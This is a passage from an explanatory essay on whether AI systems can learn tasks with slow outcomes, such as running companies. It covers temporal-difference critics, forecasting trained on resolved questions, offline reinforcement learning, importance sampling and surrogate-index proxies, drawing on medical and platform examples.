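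Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ask the same question about learning from a fixed set of records. They assume the records cover the situations and actions of the best policy reasonably well, and they make similar assumptions about the choice of functions. If each step contributes between 0 and 1 to the total, about H⁴/ε² records are enough, and in the worst case no method can succeed with fewer. The maximum total also grows with H, so if the learner only has to come within a fixed percentage of that maximum, the number of records needed grows with H².

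Some tasks succeed only if every step succeeds, just as a combination lock stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all of them are. Ren and Xie prove that any method may need on the order of 2^H records for such a task, where H is the number of steps, even if actions have perfectly predictable consequences.

The table shows how the number of episodes grows when a task has 100 decisions instead of 10, if nothing else changes.

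| Type of task | Source | Growth in episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Few situations, fixed rules, a reward after every step | Wang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Only logarithmic |
| Only the total is visible, and the learner can explore | Chen and colleagues | At most 1,000 times |
| Only the total is visible, and the learner has fixed records | Ren and Xie | 100 times in the worst case |
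| Every step must succeed, and the learner has fixed records | Ren and Xie | About 10²⁷ times in the worst case |

Running a company mixes these cases. Most decisions add or subtract a little value, and a company can recover from many mistakes. But it must meet some requirements every month, such as having enough cash to pay the staff. Claim 4 is right about tasks consisting entirely of such requirements. For other tasks, a longer horizon increases the number of episodes needed for learning, but not exponentially. But even a number that grows with H² is far too large at 12,500 decisions if every episode takes five years.

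### How a distant goal can give immediate feedback

The strongest reply to the credit assignment problem is that a system doesn't have to wait for the final result to learn. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, how an AI system could learn to build a start-up that might pay off only once in ten years. Sutton replied that researchers already know how to do this with temporal-difference learning, a method he invented.

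The system learns a value function, which predicts the final result from the present situation. A chess program's goal is to win the game, but when it captures a piece, its predicted chance of winning rises immediately. The rise reinforces the move that led to the capture. Sutton argues that progress in a start-up can reinforce the steps that led to it in the same way.

After each step from a situation s to a new situation s′, the system updates its prediction:

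V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)].

V is the value function, r is any reward received during the step, and α sets how far the prediction moves. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things look than they did one step earlier.

Suppose the system expects its company to be worth $2.0 million at the end of the five years. It then signs a contract with a large customer, and the value function predicts $2.6 million for the new situation. No reward has arrived yet, so r is 0 and the error is

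0 + 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6 million dollars.

The policy becomes more likely to sign such contracts. With α = 0.1, the system also raises its prediction for the earlier situation from $2.0 million to $2.06 million, because that situation offered a chance to sign one. Both changes can happen on the day of the signing.

An accurate value function would also remove most of the noise. Suppose a company's expected value changes at random from month to month, so that one month has one-sixtieth of the variance of five years. If the benefit of a longer guarantee shows up in the value function within a month, the investor can get the answer by then, with about 670 companies in each group instead of 40,000.

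Animals may learn in a similar way. Andrew Barto, Sutton's long-time collaborator, told Communications of the ACM that when the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz collected data on dopamine, people who knew the algorithm noticed a close resemblance.

### What keeps the value function honest

This reply is weak because the value function has to be learned too. Training moves each prediction towards the next one, and only the last towards a real result. Suppose a system has never seen a final valuation and predicts $2 million in every situation. Whatever happens, the error is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. The error would also be zero if it predicted $20 million in every situation. Without final results, the updates can make the predictions consistent with each other but not correct.

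The same problem can affect a more plausible value function. Suppose it overrates large customers, who tend to demand discounts and leave in the fourth year. The value function will keep rewarding the system for signing them, and nothing will correct the error until some companies have reached that year. Training also pushes the policy toward situations that the value function overrates.

A value function may still need far fewer final results than direct comparisons of decisions, because it only has to learn how much various situations are worth, not how each decision affects the final value. If 100 finished companies were once in roughly the same situation, their average final value estimates what that situation is worth with a standard error of $500,000. This is too coarse to judge a single guarantee, but it is enough to distinguish a promising company from a struggling one. Vernade and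 colleagues' algorithm divides the learning in a similar way, and it too fails if the link between early signals and final results changes.

Some tasks provide real rewards along the way. If a company's owner cares about total profit, each month's profit is part of the final result, and the value function has to predict only what remains. If the owner cares instead about the company's eventual sale price, there may be no real reward until the sale. Drug development is closer to the second case, because a compound that fails its last trial earns nothing, however well it did in the earlier ones.

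Patel also asked whether this kind of learning could supply enough information to learn a whole job. Sutton answered that a system learns from everything it observes, and that the reward is only a small part of that. In his design, a separate model of the world predicts what will follow each action, such as how many customers will leave after a price rise. The system can test these predictions within weeks. This is a good answer to the objection that final scores contain very little information. But the model predicts only what will happen, and the value function still has to estimate how much that matters for the final result.

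Sutton's reply also requires the value function to judge situations that no finished company has been in. In the same interview, he says that current deep learning has no reliable way to make a system generalise well, and that researchers adjust their designs by hand until something works. A chess program can check its generalisations by playing millions more games, but a system that runs companies would have to wait years for the same check.

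### Dividing up the final result

Other methods are designed to divide the credit better among the steps of a finished episode. RUDDER, a 2019 method for return redistribution, trains a model to predict the final reward from a partial record of the episode. Each step's credit is the change it makes to the prediction. If the predicted value of a company is $1.5 million before it hires a sales director and $1.4 million afterwards, the decision to hire gets −$100,000. If signing the next contract raises the prediction to $2.1 million, that decision gets $700,000.

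Hindsight credit assignment uses the outcome to reassess earlier actions. Suppose a system buys insurance in 20% of the cases where it faces a certain risk, but in 30% of such cases at companies that later succeeded. Buying insurance then deserves some credit for the success, because it was more common at those companies than overall.

These methods can learn more from each result, but they need finished episodes. They can also treat a sign of success as a cause. A company might rent a larger office because it is already doing well, and a predictor without access to its sales figures may attribute its success to the office.

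### Critics in current training

Developers of language models often call a value function a critic. Many stopped using critics for mathematical problems because it is hard to train one that judges thousands of tokens reliably, and comparing several attempts at the same problem is simpler. Longer tasks have revived interest in critics. Zhang describes ArCHer, a 2024 method that trains a critic to judge whole turns of an interaction. ArCHer succeeded on multi-turn tasks where a standard method with a single reward per episode had failed. AgentPRM, from 2025, also uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of each turn.

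Taylor and Taylor (2026) explain in *Scaling to Long Horizons* why their company, General Reasoning, favours critics for long tasks. Training hardware sits idle until attempts finish. Developers can keep it in use by updating the model on whichever attempts finish first, but the slower attempts then come from an old version of the model. In the company's experience, training still works if that version is up to about eight updates old. An attempt that takes weeks would exceed this limit, so training would have to pause until it finished. A critic allows the model to learn before the attempt ends, but developers must train a second model and accept its errors.

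With eight updates, one a year, the investor who founds 200 companies a year would get each result from a version only about four updates old. That gap is small because the updates are so infrequent. A critic would allow many more updates, and each would depend on predictions that no final result had yet confirmed.

In training like Alibaba's, such errors wouldn't last long, because a critic could compare its predictions with thousands of real scores every day. A critic for companies that run for five years would have no finished company to learn from until the fifth year, unless it could use companies that other people had already run.

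## Can outcomes that have already arrived replace the wait?

The most direct objection to the argument that slow outcomes rule out training is that people have already run millions of companies, tested thousands of drugs and reorganised school systems many times, and most of the results have arrived. A developer who wants five-year results doesn't have to start companies and wait, because companies founded in 2015 had produced theirs by 2020.

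Developers can use old results in two ways. They can train a forecaster by showing a model only what people knew on some past date, having it predict what would happen next, and rewarding it for how closely its prediction matches what did happen. Or they can use offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy only from records of other people's decisions and their results.

### How a forecaster learns from the past

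Suppose a developer asks a model to forecast, as of 1 March 2025, whether an airline will go bankrupt by 1 May. The model reads news articles from before March, reasons about them and gives a probability p. The developer already has the answer y, which is 1 if the airline went bankrupt and 0 if it didn't. Most experiments of this kind calculate the reward from the Brier score, (p − y)². A lower score is better, and a forecaster that always says 50% gets 0.25.

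The Brier score favours honest probabilities. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. A model that says 90% when the true chance is 70% makes its expected score worse by 0.04.

The airline took two months to fail or survive, but a training episode lasts only as long as the model takes to read the question and answer it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and 100,000 more generated by a language model. Their experiments took about three days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each result provides at most one bit, so the 110,000 results provide up to 110,000 bits, more than 200 times as many as the investor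 gets from 1,000 companies.

On 1,265 later questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.215. The best trained version, which combined seven answers to each question, scored 0.190, better than OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but well behind Polymarket's bettors (0.151). The test questions included whether Apple would launch an iPhone on a certain day and whether Southampton would win a football match.

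*Future-as-Label*, a follow-up by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), used only 5,120 questions, about events a few days to several weeks ahead. Its reward was a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. On 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times as large without this training scored 0.211.

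Both experiments come largely from Lightning Rod Labs, a company with its own system for generating such questions, but other groups have found gains too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions. Most of the questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, had no fixed list of answers. The model they trained saw only articles published at least a month before each answer arrived. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than an OpenAI model about fifteen times its size.

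When Chandak and colleagues used only a version of the Brier score as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because an unconfident guess earned little even when it was right. Adding a bonus for correct answers reduced that share to about 4%.

A model can also learn from several forecasts of the same outcome. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had a model search for news and forecast each event on several dates, which produced 3,965 forecasts from 1,028 events. After training, the model answered 50.5% of test questions correctly, up from 41.6%, although its probabilities were still worse than the crowd's. With one forecast per event, it reached only 47.2%. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than 14 days before the answer.

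However, training on outcomes isn't yet the main reason AI systems forecast well. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments has been an off-the-shelf model combined with a system that gathers relevant information.

### Why the questions look only weeks ahead

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) used longer forecasting periods than most studies, but even these were only 7 to 90 days, far short of five years. Studies use such short periods mainly because a language model may already have read how events turned out.

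*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement from the US central bank. If its training data include commentary from 2022, it can remember that inflation rose instead of inferring this from the statement. Rewarding the right answer would then teach the model to remember better. The same would happen with a company founded in 2015, at least if it became well known.

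Developers use events that happened after the model's training data end. The model that Ye and colleagues used came out in July 2025, and their training forecasts date from August 2025 to February 2026. Every question has to begin and end between the model's last training data and the present, so if that gap is one year, no question can cover more than a year. Training on five-year questions requires a model whose data ended at least five years ago, which in late 2026 means a model from before ChatGPT. With a current model, developers would have to wait until 2031.

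This also explains why developers can train a model on questions about next week without using past events. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day about events that haven't happened yet, stores the model's forecasts and fills in the rewards when the answers arrive, which works because the wait is short.

Even recent questions can give away their answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways this happens:

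- **The choice of question.** Suppose that in 2025 a developer asks a model a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A model that can tell that the developer already has the answer can work out that it must be no.
- **The search engine.** A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.
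- **The model's stated cut-off.** One version of GPT-4o normally denied knowing about events after October 2023. When the prompt gave a later cut-off, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November, although it may have guessed.

The first problem is especially bad for slow outcomes. A question such as "Will this company ever go bankrupt?" has an answer so far only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that for at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, the answer could be inferred from the fact that the question had resolved so soon.

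These leaks can harm training as well as testing. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' system first selected contained their own answers. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

### Models that have never read the ending

Another solution is to train a language model from scratch on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. A developer could ask the 2013 version of DatedGPT about any five-year period since then, and could ask talkie about most of the twentieth century.

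Such models are weak, because there is less old text. Each DatedGPT model trained on about 100 billion tokens, whereas ordinary models train on trillions. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. A model that reads balance sheets badly will learn little from how companies turned out. A model whose text ends in 1913 would also learn mostly from an economy that no longer exists.

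It isn't clear how much of a model's accuracy comes from already knowing the outcome. The DatedGPT paper found that this knowledge gave ordinary models a statistically significant advantage in predicting stock returns from news. But *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found only a modest effect in a similar task. Both papers tested short-term movements in share prices, which few people write about afterwards. The effect is probably larger for predictions of whether a company will succeed or fail, because people write about bankruptcies and famous successes for years.

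Training on past outcomes also teaches the model what happened, so a model that has learned the results of 2016 no longer knows only what was known in 2013. Paleka and colleagues point out that sorting the questions by date doesn't fully solve this, because the model then always knows about events shortly before the next answer and so practises only short forecasts.

A developer with a model from 2005 who wanted to keep every forecast five years long would have to train it on questions about 2005 to 2010, then 2010 to 2015, and so on. Twenty years of history would allow four rounds, as it did for the investor. Each round could take a day instead of five years, and could include every company with good records. But a fifth round would have to reuse years the model had already seen.

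The developer might be able to ignore this rule, since Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on questions in date order and in random order. Most results are little help in predicting one another; knowing who won a Ukrainian vote, for example, doesn't help a model predict an Indian cricket score. But over five years, a single recession or pandemic affects thousands of companies, and a model could learn about it from a few of their results. Repeating questions is riskier than shuffling them. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once in their 2025 experiment, because on a second pass the model "learns the future".

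### Learning a policy from other people's decisions

A developer can use offline reinforcement learning to train a system to manage companies rather than forecast their results. The training records might show what situations the managers of a thousand companies faced, what they did, and what each company was finally worth. The system estimates the value of each action in each situation and learns a policy of choosing the action with the highest estimate.

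This policy can be better than any of the managers. If one company set prices well but hired badly, and another did the reverse, the system can combine the first company's pricing with the second's hiring.

Problems arise when the learned policy favors an action that the managers seldom took. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, identifies this gap between the recorded policy and the learned one as the field's key challenge. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system that overrates an action will try it, get a poor result and correct the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, training updates the estimates only for actions in the records, as *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains.

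Choosing the highest estimate makes these errors worse. Suppose ten untried actions would each make a company worth $2 million, and the system's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $500,000. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about $770,000 too high. The policy will choose that action, and no result will arrive to show that it was no better than the others.

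*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common remedies. One keeps the policy close to what the people in the records did, and the other uses deliberately low estimates of future rewards. Both reduce the risk of unexpectedly bad results, but they also discourage the system from trying anything very different from what human managers have done.

### Missing failures and hidden causes

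The records may also be misleading about the actions they do contain, because failed companies leave fewer records. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. Someone in 2024 could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. But hardly anyone writes about a closed company's revenue, so a system that generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce that question.

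Suppose 1,000 companies borrow heavily and another 1,000 grow only from their own profits. 100 of the borrowers survive, worth $50 million on average, and 800 of the cautious companies survive, worth $8 million on average. If failures count as zero, the borrowers average $5 million and the cautious companies $6.4 million. An archive of survivors would show averages of $50 million and $8 million, so a system that learned from it would borrow as much as it could.

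An archive that includes every failure can still leave out a hidden cause, like the customers' eagerness in the earlier pricing example. Suppose demand is strong for 100 companies and weak for another 100, and opening a second shop makes no difference to either group.

| Demand | Companies that open a second shop | Companies that don't | Success rate, with or without a second shop |
|---|---|---|---|
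| Strong | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| Weak | 20 | 80 | 10% |

Of the 100 companies that open a second shop, 42 succeed, compared with 18 of the 100 that don't open one. If the records leave out demand, opening a second shop seems to more than double the chance of success.

A forecaster can correctly use this pattern to predict a 42% chance of success, given only that a company has opened a second shop. But a manager who opened a second shop to raise the chance of success from 18% to 42% would gain nothing. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would show the same two percentages.

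### Why re-weighting old records fails over long horizons

Importance sampling is a way to judge a new policy from old records without estimating the value of each action. It gives more weight to records in which the managers happened to act as the new policy would. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the weight of a record with H decisions as

w = ∏ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s), multiplied over all H decisions.

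Here π_old is the old managers' policy and π_new is the new one.

Suppose the managers said yes to half of all proposals, and the new policy would say yes to about 66%. Each yes in a record multiplies its weight by about 1.32, and each no multiplies it by about 0.68. The average weight is 1, as it should be. But the average of the squared weight, called the second moment, is

0.5 × 1.32² + 0.5 × 0.68² ≈ 1.1.

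For 100 independent decisions, the second moment is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If the size of a company's result is unrelated to its weight, the variance of the estimate is roughly 13,800 times what it would be with records from the new policy itself. The investor would therefore need about 138,000 old companies to learn as much as from trying the new policy in ten.

| Decisions in each record | Old records needed to match one new trial |
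|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 117 |
| 100 | 13,800 |
| 200 | 190 million |

The estimate gets so noisy because it depends almost entirely on how a few companies happened to do. After 100 decisions, a typical company's record has a weight of about 0.005. The average weight is still 1 only because a few records, in which the managers said yes unusually often, have enormous weights.

For the 12,500 decisions a company makes in five years, the number of old records needed has 518 digits. Ten records would be enough if the new policy approved 50.7% of proposals instead of the old policy's 50%. Re-weighting can therefore evaluate a policy that differs from the old one in a few decisions, or very slightly in many, but not a new way of running a company.

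More refined methods weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it, or weight situations instead of whole histories. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that these methods don't always reduce the variance, but under some conditions they make it grow much more slowly than exponentially. Methods that estimate values can also avoid the exponential growth, under the conditions of Ren and Xie's result for rewards that add up over the steps.

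Re-weighting is also difficult with business records because they seldom show how likely a manager was to make a different choice, so the developer has to guess π_old. If no manager ever took a certain action, π_old is zero and no weight can make up for the missing record.

### Judging events and choosing actions

Old results are therefore much more useful for teaching a system to judge how likely events are than for teaching it what to do. A forecaster can learn from them how often restaurants close in their first year, or how late large building projects tend to finish. Some of this skill lasts beyond the training period. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), the last training result came from December 2023 and the first test decision from May 2025. The smaller model's score still rose from 24.0 to 47.0, although most of the gain came from a training stage before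 reinforcement learning.

There is much less evidence about forecasts over several years. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on questions reaching to 2028, but could check only whether its answers were consistent with each other, not whether they were correct. Talkie's developers measured how surprising later events were to their model. They report, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, that surprise rose after the cut-off, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

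A good long-range forecaster would still be useful for training. It could serve as the value function in Sutton's reply, estimating a company's final value from companies that had already finished. The system would then have a critic on its first day instead of in its fifth year. But the critic would assign high values to second shops, for the reason given above, and the system would open too many of them until its own companies' results arrived.

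Records of past decisions are more trustworthy when the decisions were made at random. Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random, and some cities fill places at popular schools by lottery, so no hidden factor can have influenced who got what. Decades of randomized trials could teach a system a good deal about which kinds of treatment work, but there are few such records for business strategy because companies rarely choose their strategies at random.

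## How well do early proxies stand in for the distant outcome?

An investor can also use old records to learn how a company's first months relate to its final value, then measure a new company early and predict what it will eventually be worth. This early measurement is called a proxy, and a reward based on it can arrive in weeks instead of years.

Medicine has used proxies for decades. Cancer researchers measure whether tumours shrink because it takes years to find out whether patients live longer. The best-known definition of a valid proxy also comes from medicine.

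### When a proxy is valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate endpoint, the medical term for a proxy, has to do. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a trial that finds no effect on the surrogate should also be valid evidence that the treatment has no effect on the real outcome. His main criterion is

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S).

Here λ is the rate at which patients die at time t, S is the surrogate measured up to that time, and Z is the treatment. If a doctor knows the surrogate, learning which treatment a patient received should not change the doctor's estimate of that patient's risk of death. The surrogate must also predict the outcome.

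A proxy can correlate with an outcome and still not show whether a treatment changes that outcome. People with tobacco-stained fingers get lung cancer more often, but washing their fingers wouldn't prevent it. A proxy can also be valid for one treatment and not for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes. Prentice's main requirement is that the proxy account for the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

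A single measurement rarely does that. A smaller class may raise pupils' later earnings through mathematics, language and social skills, and a mathematics test captures only the first. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measurements into one prediction of the final outcome. Their method needs three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** In the new experiment, nothing hidden influences both who gets the treatment and how they do. Random assignment guarantees this.
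- **Surrogacy.** This is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the early measurements together.
- **Comparability.** The link between the early measurements and the final outcome is the same in the old data as in the new experiment.

The last two make up the surrogacy condition that Vernade and colleagues' algorithm relied on. A World Bank blog post gives an example in which comparability is doubtful. A researcher measures how job training affects employment in Guatemala over the first few months, then uses Mexican social security records to estimate the effect over a whole career.

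Athey and colleagues prove that nobody can test these assumptions with the data the method uses. The old records contain final outcomes but not the new treatment, and the new experiment contains the treatment but no final outcomes. An investor who tries a new strategy can't confirm that a proxy is valid for it until some companies that used the strategy have reached their final outcomes.

### Building a surrogate index

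The simplest version of the method takes three steps. The researcher first uses old records to fit an equation that predicts the final outcome Y from the early measurements S and background facts X, such as age:

Y ≈ β₀ + β_S × S + β_X × X.

The researcher then runs the new experiment, collects the early measurements and uses the equation to predict each participant's final outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index. The estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the untreated group's.

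Athey and colleagues tested this on a Californian job training programme from the 1980s, for which they had nine years of employment records. In Riverside, the programme assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to training and 1,040 to a control group. Over the nine years, training raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to predict this figure using only Riverside's early results and an equation fitted to 13,725 people in three other places. They fitted the equation without using information about who had received training in those places.

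| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index was close to the nine-year result. Assuming that the early effect would last would have overestimated that result by more than 80%, because the programme's benefits faded. With only one quarter of data, the index was far too low.

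Athey and colleagues had the full records, so they could test the assumptions, which held only partly. They found little sign that training affected later employment except through the first six quarters. But Riverside's participants later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same background and the same first six quarters, so comparability failed. The estimate was still good, perhaps because a difference that affects the treated and untreated groups equally cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

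Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would have been compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The index's standard error doesn't include the risk that the equation is wrong for the new treatment. It is smaller than that of the direct nine-year measurement because the index leaves out chance variation in the later years.

The index did less well in nine long-running trials of development programmes, where it underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, possibly because it missed some of the ways the programmes helped. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that the index will instead overestimate effects if a hidden factor raises both the early measurement and the final outcome. Strong demand is such a factor for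 companies, as it was with the second shops.

### How much faster a system can learn

In *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2019), Mann, Gowal and colleagues calculated how much time a good proxy can save. In their main example, an online shop predicts whether customers will finish an e-book within 90 days of buying it. The proxy is how far they have read after one day.

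The researchers split the forecast into two parts, much as Vernade and colleagues later did:

p(y | x) = Σ g(y | z) × h(z | x), summed over the possible proxy values z.

Here x is the book, z is the proxy and y is the outcome. The first part, g, is the chance that a reader who reached z will finish, and the second, h, is the chance that a reader of book x reaches z. The shop can update h for a new book after a day. It learns g more slowly, but can use data from all its books at once if the surrogacy condition holds.

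They measure regret, which here means how much worse the forecasts score than those of the best possible forecaster. N is the number of books, and D is the number of forecasts the shop makes before the first outcome arrives. A forecaster that ignores the proxy can have a regret of the order of D × N, because it may have to make D uninformed forecasts for every new book. With the proxy, regret is at most of the order of

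(D + 1) × |Y| × |Z| × ln(T/|Z|) + |Z| × N × ln(T/N),

where T is the total number of forecasts, |Y| is the number of possible outcomes and |Z| is the number of possible proxy values. D and N are now in separate terms, so regret grows with D + N. If D is 1,000, N is 500, and there are two outcomes and five proxy values, the bound is about 12,500, leaving out logarithms and constants, compared with about 500,000 for D × N.

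The proxy reduces regret this much only when requests for the same new item come in a burst, before any outcome is known. If requests for all the books arrive in random order, a forecaster's regret grows with D + N even without a proxy. Requests for a new product often come in a burst, and so would requests for a new business strategy if an investor tried it in many companies at once.

In a simulation with a delay of 100 forecasts, the split forecaster could beat the direct one on such bursts even when a quarter of the proxy values were random noise. When all the values were noise, the split forecaster usually did much worse. Mann and colleagues therefore built a third version that can correct the forecast for each item if the proxy misses something. It did better than the other two at predicting activity on software projects and engagement with items from an online marketplace.

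All of these systems only make forecasts. An AI manager also chooses actions, and some actions change what the proxy means.

### Two months at Netflix and two years at Facebook

Online platforms have tested proxies more often than anyone else because they run thousands of randomized experiments a year. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 variants of the company's recommendation algorithms. They built an index from the first 14 days of each experiment and compared its results with the effect measured over 63 days.

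The two verdicts agreed about 95% of the time. Of the variants that a company would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit over 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the variants with a significant 63-day benefit. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company relying on the index would need about 53% more experiments to find the same improvements, but shorter tests could let it run up to four times as many.

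These results are weaker than they look. About 79% of the variants had no significant effect over 63 days, so an index that never showed an effect would have matched the 63-day result 79% of the time. The 63-day outcome was also an average of daily measurements that included the first 14 days, so the proxy made up more than a fifth of the outcome it was predicting. And 63 days is only about a thirtieth of five years.

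Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities had learned from such experiments. The experts largely agreed that an early benefit rarely turns into long-term harm, or the reverse. The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including pricing, content quality, and games that charge players so much that they leave.

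| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality signals to rank posts | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |

In all three cases, an AI system trained on the early result would have learned the wrong lesson. Decisions about pricing and quality are also among the most important a company makes, so reversals may be more common for a manager than for a team that adjusts recommendations. The experts' impression that reversals are rare also rests on limited evidence. Platforms usually stop experiments early when results are very good or very bad, and Sigerson and colleagues say there is little systematic public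 evidence on how effects change over time.

### A discount that raises the wrong number

Suppose the investor has records of 1,000 finished companies that sold subscriptions for $100 a month and never offered discounts. The more customers these companies had in their first month, the more they were worth after five years:

value ≈ $1 million + $2,000 × first-month customers.

An AI system now proposes charging half price for the first month. The investor tries this in 100 new companies and has another 100 charge full price. The discount companies average 800 customers in the first month, and the others average 500. The index predicts that the discount companies will be worth $2.6 million each and the others $2 million, so the predicted gain from the discount is $600,000 per company.

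When the price goes back to $100, the 300 extra customers leave. Serving a customer costs $50 a month, so each discount company made no profit on them. It also gave a $50 discount to each of 500 customers who would have paid the full price. After five years, the discount companies are worth $25,000 less than the others.

The equation described the old companies correctly. A company that attracted 800 customers at full price was later worth $2.6 million because many people wanted its product. A company that attracts 800 customers with a discount has a product that only 500 people want at full price. First-month sales fail Prentice's criterion because someone who knows them can still improve the forecast by asking whether there was a discount.

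The investor could add the number of customers who still pay full price in the third month. Both groups would have 500 such customers, and an index refitted to give this number most of the weight would predict little or no gain. Athey and colleagues recommend the same remedy for misleading advertisements, which get many clicks but few sales. Counting the time people spend on the seller's website as well as clicks will probably reduce the error.

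But the system could then propose a one-year contract with a large cancellation fee. Customers who regret signing would still be paying in the third month but would leave in the thirteenth. Each new measurement rules out mistakes the investor has thought of but can miss others.

### When patients did worse on drugs that improved the proxy

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors in the 1980s had drugs that suppressed these heartbeats, and it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by giving patients either a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only people whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs were known to improve the proxy in the participants.

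Journal Watch gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs early.

More early measurements might not have helped. The two groups had similar numbers of non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks. An index combining these with the extra heartbeats would probably still have favoured the drugs. The trial's final report could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths, so nobody could have chosen a better proxy by reasoning about the mechanism.

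Ten months was enough to detect the harm here because it was large and death was common. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors were wrong to extend the result to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. Real outcomes from one group of patients can mislead doctors about another group, just as a proxy can.

Cancer drugs provide a broader record. The usual proxies are the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%, and the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier count of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2008 to 2012, in which 67% of the approvals relied on a proxy. After 4.5 years on the market, 86% of the drugs approved this way either had failed to show that patients lived longer or had an unknown effect on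 survival.

The 86% combines drugs that failed with drugs that nobody had tested well enough, so it doesn't mean that 86% were useless. A real benefit could also be small and therefore hard to detect. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* reports a median survival gain of only 2.1 months in the trials that measured it. Still, most of the approvals overall had no confirmed survival benefit after more than four years.

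### Choosing the best of a thousand plans

A proxy that measures the distant outcome well can still be a poor target for optimization. Suppose that an AI system writes 1,000 business plans, that the index scores each one, and that the investor uses the highest-scoring plan. Suppose also that the correlation between the plans' scores and their true values is 0.5.

If scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution, the best of 1,000 plans scores 3.24 standard deviations above average. Its expected true value is

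0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 standard deviations above average.

The plan's true value is only half its score, but the plan is still much better than an ordinary one. Searching through more plans also helps. The highest-scoring of a million plans would score about 4.86 and have an expected true value of 2.43.

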